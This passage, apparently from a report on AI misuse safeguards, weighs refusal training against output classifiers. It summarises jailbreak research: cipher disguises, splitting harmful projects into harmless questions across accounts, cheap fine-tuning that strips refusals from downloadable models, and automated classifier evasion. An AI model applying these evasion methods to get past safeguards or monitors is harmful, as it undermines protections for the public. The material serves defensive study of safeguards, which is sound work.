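Even a very low false positive rate adds up over such a task. If each step has an independent 0.05% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is

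1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At 0.38% per step, it would be about 98%. Trained refusals add up in the same way. *RefusalBench* points out that a single refusal can end an automated research project, because the next program in the chain never gets its input.

Handing the request to a weaker model reduces the harm of wrongly flagging it. A patient asking about a blood test probably gets a good enough answer from Opus 5, and the session can continue. A researcher who needs Fable 5's extra ability still loses it, but at least knows why.

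Users are worst off when they don't know that a safeguard is limiting the model's answers. A researcher who is unaware of the restriction may blame their own prompt, or trust a worse answer than the model could have given. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic initially applied an invisible safeguard to Fable 5's work on developing advanced language models. After complaints, the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible.

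### Why the computing cost fell

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost. They based this on Anthropic's prices for each model and an average exchange of 19,323 prompt tokens and 607 answer tokens.

Anthropic's list prices at the time show where the money went. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Claude 3.5 Haiku, on which the classifiers were based, cost $0.80 per million read. For a million average exchanges, this gives

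guarded model: 19,323 × $3 + 607 × $15 ≈ $67,100

input classifier: 19,323 × $0.80 ≈ $15,500

output classifier: 607 × $0.80 ≈ $490

The two classifiers together add about 24% to computing, in line with the published figure. Almost all of this comes from reading the prompt a second time. The output classifier adds less than 1%, but the estimate assumes that it reads the finished answer in one pass. Scoring an answer while it streams may take more computing.

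The exchange classifier that replaced this pair needed 50% more computing, or 150 if the pair's computing is set at 100. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced this in two main ways. A newer classifier with more efficient software needed about a third as much computing, which lowers the figure to about 50. Running it on only the 5.5% of exchanges flagged by the probe, which itself needs almost no computing, lowers the figure to about 2.8. That is most of the 3.5 they report for the whole system.

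If the original pair added 23.7%, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The same second-stage classifier would add a percentage about five times as large to the cost of running a model that was a fifth as expensive.

Refusal training is a one-off cost for each model, while detection costs more as traffic grows. For a company that spends $500 million a year running its chatbot, a detection overhead of 23.7% would add almost $120 million a year, while 1% would add $5 million. Avoiding the larger bill might have justified a lot of extra safety training, but avoiding the smaller one probably wouldn't.

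Staff are a further cost. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It has also paid outsiders to find weaknesses, including payments of $95,000 during the 2025 test of the prototype.

### Repairing a defence after a jailbreak

To repair refusal training, a developer has to change the main model. This can take little training data. Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful examples to teach a model to refuse even partway through an answer. Testing takes more work, because the retraining might have changed the model's other abilities, such as writing code, translating and answering medical questions. The repair may also fail to generalise, as Anthropic's researchers found when they trained a model against attacks that had worked.

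Developers can fix weak refusals quickly when they have to. OpenAI fixed GPT-6.2 Astra's weak refusals on screening evasion before release, while SecureBio was still testing the model. Such fixes are harder to make once millions of people rely on a model's current behaviour.

A classifier performs only one task, so updating it requires less retesting than updating a model trained to refuse. Engineers can edit the classifier's written rules, generate new examples and retrain it without changing the main model. They still need to test it against old attacks as well as new ones. Sharma and colleagues warn that a classifier can improve overall while becoming much weaker against one kind of jailbreak.

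*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single example of a new attack. The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each with an input classifier in front. For each strategy, a language model wrote about 1,000 variations on the example, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then used these variations to update the defence in five ways.

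Retraining the input classifier worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on held-out altered versions. It refused only slightly more harmless WildChat prompts than before. Automatically written text-matching rules also did well on the original attacks but much worse on the altered ones, the usual weakness of such rules. Generating more variations helped far more than using a more capable model to write them.

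The low refusal rate may make the updated classifier look slightly better than it is. The retraining included harmless WildChat prompts, and the researchers think the original classifier had probably not been trained on any, so part of the improvement may come from learning what WildChat prompts look like. The attackers also had no chance to study the updated classifier and try again.

Peng and colleagues repaired an input classifier, but their method depended on checking outputs. They assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after delivering it, using a check too slow or expensive to run while the user waited. A developer who never notices the first successful jailbreak has no example to learn from. They measured how well each repair worked but did not measure how long a company would need to make one.

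Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that updating a classifier can take weeks. Eighteen days after the US government imposed export controls, the company announced its classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. Rewriting the biology rules took several weeks, as Anthropic consulted experts inside and outside the company about what to permit, generated new training data, and checked that the retrained classifier still caught dangerous requests. Editing a rule takes minutes, so most of that time presumably went on deciding what to permit and testing the result.

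For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now proposes to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Measures deployed this quickly will probably have to be broad, like the classifier against Amazon's technique, so legitimate users will get more false alarms until engineers can refine them.

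## What does output detection miss, and where can it not be used?

Output detection works best when a harmful answer is readable, arrives in one piece, is about a subject the classifier's rules cover, and comes from a server the developer controls. Attackers can try to avoid each condition, and some don't hold even without an attack, such as when people download a model and run it themselves. Refusal training helps on subjects that no classifier covers, but it does little better than detection when an attacker splits a project into harmless questions or retrains a downloaded model.

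### Subjects outside the rules

A classifier detects only the kinds of harm its developer trained it to find. The rules for Cunningham and colleagues' system cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it would probably let through an answer that helps someone write a scam email. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, the model's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). The model's own refusals are probably the main protection against fraud and harassment.

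Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute attacks the leading companies' models, reports that one model took the team about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other kinds of harm. He attributes the difference to the company's dedicated work on the biological requests. Davies calls attack time a rough measure, but a thirtyfold difference within one model is hard to dismiss. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also explains that some monitoring models cover only one category of request.

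The ten-minute figure probably reflects refusal training with few other defences, though the UK AI Security Institute doesn't name the model or list its defences. If so, refusal training covers more subjects than classifiers do, but much more weakly. Its coverage is also incomplete even within a single category, where the Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

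Developers can strengthen refusals on a particular subject. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits the improvement to new training techniques. However, trained refusals have often been less effective against people who adapt their attacks.

Developers can also write classifier rules for more subjects, and some still have many left to cover. In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini and Grok were notably robust on biology but much weaker on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and on explosives, according to Cognitive Revolution. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness its testers found belonged to a known class of attack with existing defences.

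Output detection is harder to use for cybersecurity than for biology. Most people seldom ask about biology, so a developer can block many harmless biology questions along with the dangerous ones. When FAR.AI's Adam Gleave asked Fable 5 how brewers ferment sake, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model, which was a small loss. Blocking cybersecurity requests as broadly would stop a lot of ordinary programming. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence on a computer, isn't very different from writing an operating system driver. AI companies also get much of their revenue from coding agents.

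### Answers in disguise

Even when the rules cover a subject, an attacker can ask the model for an answer that looks harmless when read without the prompt. Developers can counter this with classifiers that judge the whole exchange, as Anthropic's newer ones do. Disguise also has a drawback for the attacker, because the model has to solve the problem and keep up the disguise at the same time.

Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first and 49% under the second. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. A beginner relying on answers like these would make a lot of mistakes.

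More capable models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They applied the jailbreaks to harmless questions from five biology tests, to measure the loss without asking for anything dangerous. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, much as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting lost 7.7%.

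Stronger models seem to lose less mainly because they are better at decoding. In transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

The two studies used different attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the large losses on Opus 4 no longer reliably indicate how much capability an attacker loses by using disguise. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on capability loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

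Jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance on harder work. Across all the models, they lowered accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five tests, and by 12.0% on the test that depends most on recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40% on average.

A small loss from disguise could add up over a long project. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a 20-step project that someone with full help from a model has a 36% chance of finishing. If disguise reduced the chance of completing each step by 7.7%, the chance of finishing would fall to about 7%. However, a test score is only a loose guide to success in a laboratory, and an attacker can ask the same question several times.

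A jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities still has to evade the classifier, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't evade Anthropic's current classifiers. On 25 harmful biology prompts, some complex ciphers evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack that left the question unchanged evaded it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, so capability loss offers almost no protection against that attack. The developer is more likely to catch the attacker during the automated search for such an attack, which has to try many prompts and will probably trigger the classifier along the way.

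A more capable model may also be able to write in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor can't read, as Wei and colleagues argued. In the UK AI Security Institute's data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Developers therefore can't expect a more capable model to resist attacks well enough to make up for a weaker monitor.

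### A harmful project in harmless pieces

Some harmful projects don't require any harmful answers from a model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, cite the man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked directly how to build a bomb.

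A classifier that judges each answer separately is unlikely to block answers like these, because many people want the same information for ordinary reasons. Refusal training has the same weakness, because the model normally can't see the user's other conversations and so can't connect a question with one from last week.

To measure how much this helps an attacker, Brown and colleagues prepared 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and small, unrestricted models usually got wrong. A small model split each question into harmless-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and used the replies to choose an answer.

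| Stronger model | Correct when asked directly | Correct when split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most with the models that refused most often. GPT-5's refusals still had some effect, since it answered only about 48% of the parts. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, and picking the right option is much easier than carrying out a dangerous procedure. The results show that splitting can get around refusals, but not that it would enable someone to complete a weapons project.

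Brown and colleagues also tested whether detectors could identify the parts of split questions. They report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts. After further training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on the jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the parts.

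Reviewing each user's history worked better than judging single prompts. The researchers' system scores every prompt a user sends, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and gives them to a language model to judge together. Keeping the most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent stops an attacker from displacing old questions with harmless ones. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

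An AUC of 0.86 means the system ranks a random harmless user as more suspicious than a random attacker about one time in seven. That could be good enough to choose accounts for closer review, but not to ban people automatically. An attacker can also mix in many harmless questions, which considerably raised the false positive rate of every detector in the study.

Companies are nevertheless moving in this direction. OpenAI says that it improved the ability of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to use context from several conversations.

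### Attackers with several accounts

Reviewing a user's history works only if the company can tell which requests come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much protection is possible when the company can't.

Suppose three accounts each ask for a different part of a program. They might belong to three unrelated programmers or to one attacker who will combine the parts into something harmful. If the accounts have nothing visible in common, the company's records are identical in both cases. Neither a better classifier nor a probe would help, because anything the company calculates from the requests would also be the same.

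To stop such a project, the company needs to block only one of its parts. But it can't tell the attacker's request for that part from anyone else's, so it has to block all of them. If the attacker tries each part once, the lowest attack success rate the company can achieve is

attack success rate = 1 − B/D

B is the number of ordinary requests the company is willing to block. D is the number it would have to block to stop every project, if it blocked the part of each project that the fewest other people ask for. If B is at least as large as D, the rate is zero.

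Sun and colleagues built a test from 91 harmful programming tasks, divided into a total of 365 parts, and collected 11,393 ordinary requests for the same parts. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of these ordinary requests, or 17.5%. A company willing to block only 1% of them, or about 114, could stop fewer than 6% of attacks if it protected all the tasks equally.

These percentages cover only ordinary requests for the same parts. If such requests made up 1% of a chatbot's traffic, blocking 17.5% of them would affect less than 0.2% of all requests. A company might accept that to prevent a few very dangerous projects. It would block more ordinary requests as it added projects to the list, and some legitimate programmers would never get the part they needed.

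The company can detect attacks more easily when its ordinary users have long-standing accounts and attackers have to open new ones, because it can be stricter with new accounts. But this advantage disappears if the attacker can keep trying. In one experiment, an automated attacker that learned only from which requests the system blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that stuck to one approach. All ten defences in the study either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many ordinary requests.

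Sun and colleagues conclude that the company needs something beyond the requests, such as a reliable way to link accounts or a cost for opening new ones. Banning accounts currently does little. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic has moved to block accounts based in China, yet everyone he knows there has a Claude account because resellers make bans cheap to get around. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would make banned accounts more expensive to replace without requiring proof of identity.

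### Models that anyone can download

All these measures depend on the developer running the model. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer has no classifier in place, no logs to review and no account to ban. A company that hosts the model for customers can add its own checks, but an attacker can choose another host or use their own hardware.

Trained refusals stay in the weights, but the UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can remove them cheaply. Six small updates removed them from Llama-2-7B-Chat. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the attackers split up the tasks and assembled the results using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a downloadable model whose refusals had already been removed.

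Many attackers won't need to retrain the model, because ordinary jailbreaks work well enough, as they did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so jailbreaks that work on them will keep working. According to the summary of Davies' talk, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

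Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this approach was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. To undo it, an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned, which is a different problem from removing refusals. Someone with suitable data may still manage it. Results for these specialised models also may not carry over to chatbots.

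Classifiers on a leading closed model may delay wide access to a dangerous ability by only a few months, because people may then be able to get it from a downloadable model. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cybersecurity performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Institute argues in its trends report that this delay is still valuable because it gives society time to strengthen its defences.

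### Agents that act before they answer

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send emails. It may make hundreds of tool calls before it writes a final answer. A classifier that checks only the final answer might correctly flag a report of a successful break-in, but only after the break-in has happened.

A developer can instead check each tool call before software executes it. The call is text, so a classifier can read it, and a short pause matters less when nobody is watching the words appear. But a single call may reveal little about whether it is harmful. A command to run a file could be harmless or destructive depending on what the agent put in the file twenty steps earlier. A command to scan a network looks the same whether or not the network's owner agreed to the scan. The classifier therefore needs the history of the task, and sometimes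 information that isn't in the history.

OpenAI uses this kind of wider monitoring internally. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring the full trajectories of Astra and similar models, meaning all of an agent's actions in sequence, including its chain of thought. OpenAI presents this as protection against both misuse and harmful actions by the models themselves, but a record of the whole task would also help with jailbreaks.

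Refusal training has an advantage with agents because the model can refuse before it makes the first tool call, and it normally has the earlier steps in its context. OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. But a trained model asked to run the network scan still has to rely on the user's word that the owner agreed, and the criminals whose logs Talos studied often got help simply by claiming permission.

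Limiting an agent's tools helps even if the model doesn't refuse and the classifier fails. An agent without access to an email account can't send phishing messages from it. These limits are easiest to enforce when the agent runs on the developer's own servers. If it runs on the user's computer, the attacker controls the software that carries out the tool calls, so the developer can stop a harmful call only before sending it.

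### Applications without access to the model's internals

A company that builds a product on another company's hosted model can't add a probe, so it needs a separate classifier to screen every exchange. A separate classifier can cost much more than a probe. Anthropic's two-stage system, for example, cost much more before a probe replaced its first classifier.

Refusal training is more convenient here because the product gets the hosted model's refusals without extra work. The host's own classifiers may also protect it. But a product may need rules that the host doesn't have. For example, a bank may not want its chatbot to recommend investments, and it can add a text classifier to catch such recommendations without retraining the model.

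Such a classifier can be fairly simple. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, describe one that needs only the text and a set of examples labelled harmful or harmless. They train a model to give texts with the same label similar embeddings, then group the examples and use the centre of each group as a prototype. The detector compares a new text with the nearest prototype of each kind:

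P(harmful) = exp(−dₕ/T) / ( exp(−dₕ/T) + exp(−d_b/T) )

Here dₕ is the distance to the nearest harmful prototype and d_b is the distance to the nearest harmless one. T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between the two distances. If dₕ is 0.2, d_b is 0.5 and T is 0.1, the probability is about 95%.

On four benchmarks, the detector's AUC was between 0.17 and 0.31 higher than Llama Guard 3's. The comparison favours the new detector because Qiu and Li adapted it to each benchmark but used Llama Guard as Meta released it. In a test on multi-turn conversations, the detector was more accurate when it used all the user's messages so far than when it used only the latest one.

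Each example is labeled only as harmful or not, so the detector doesn't need a list of forbidden categories. But it may miss harmful text that doesn't resemble any of its examples, so an application's developer would have to keep collecting examples as users found new attacks.
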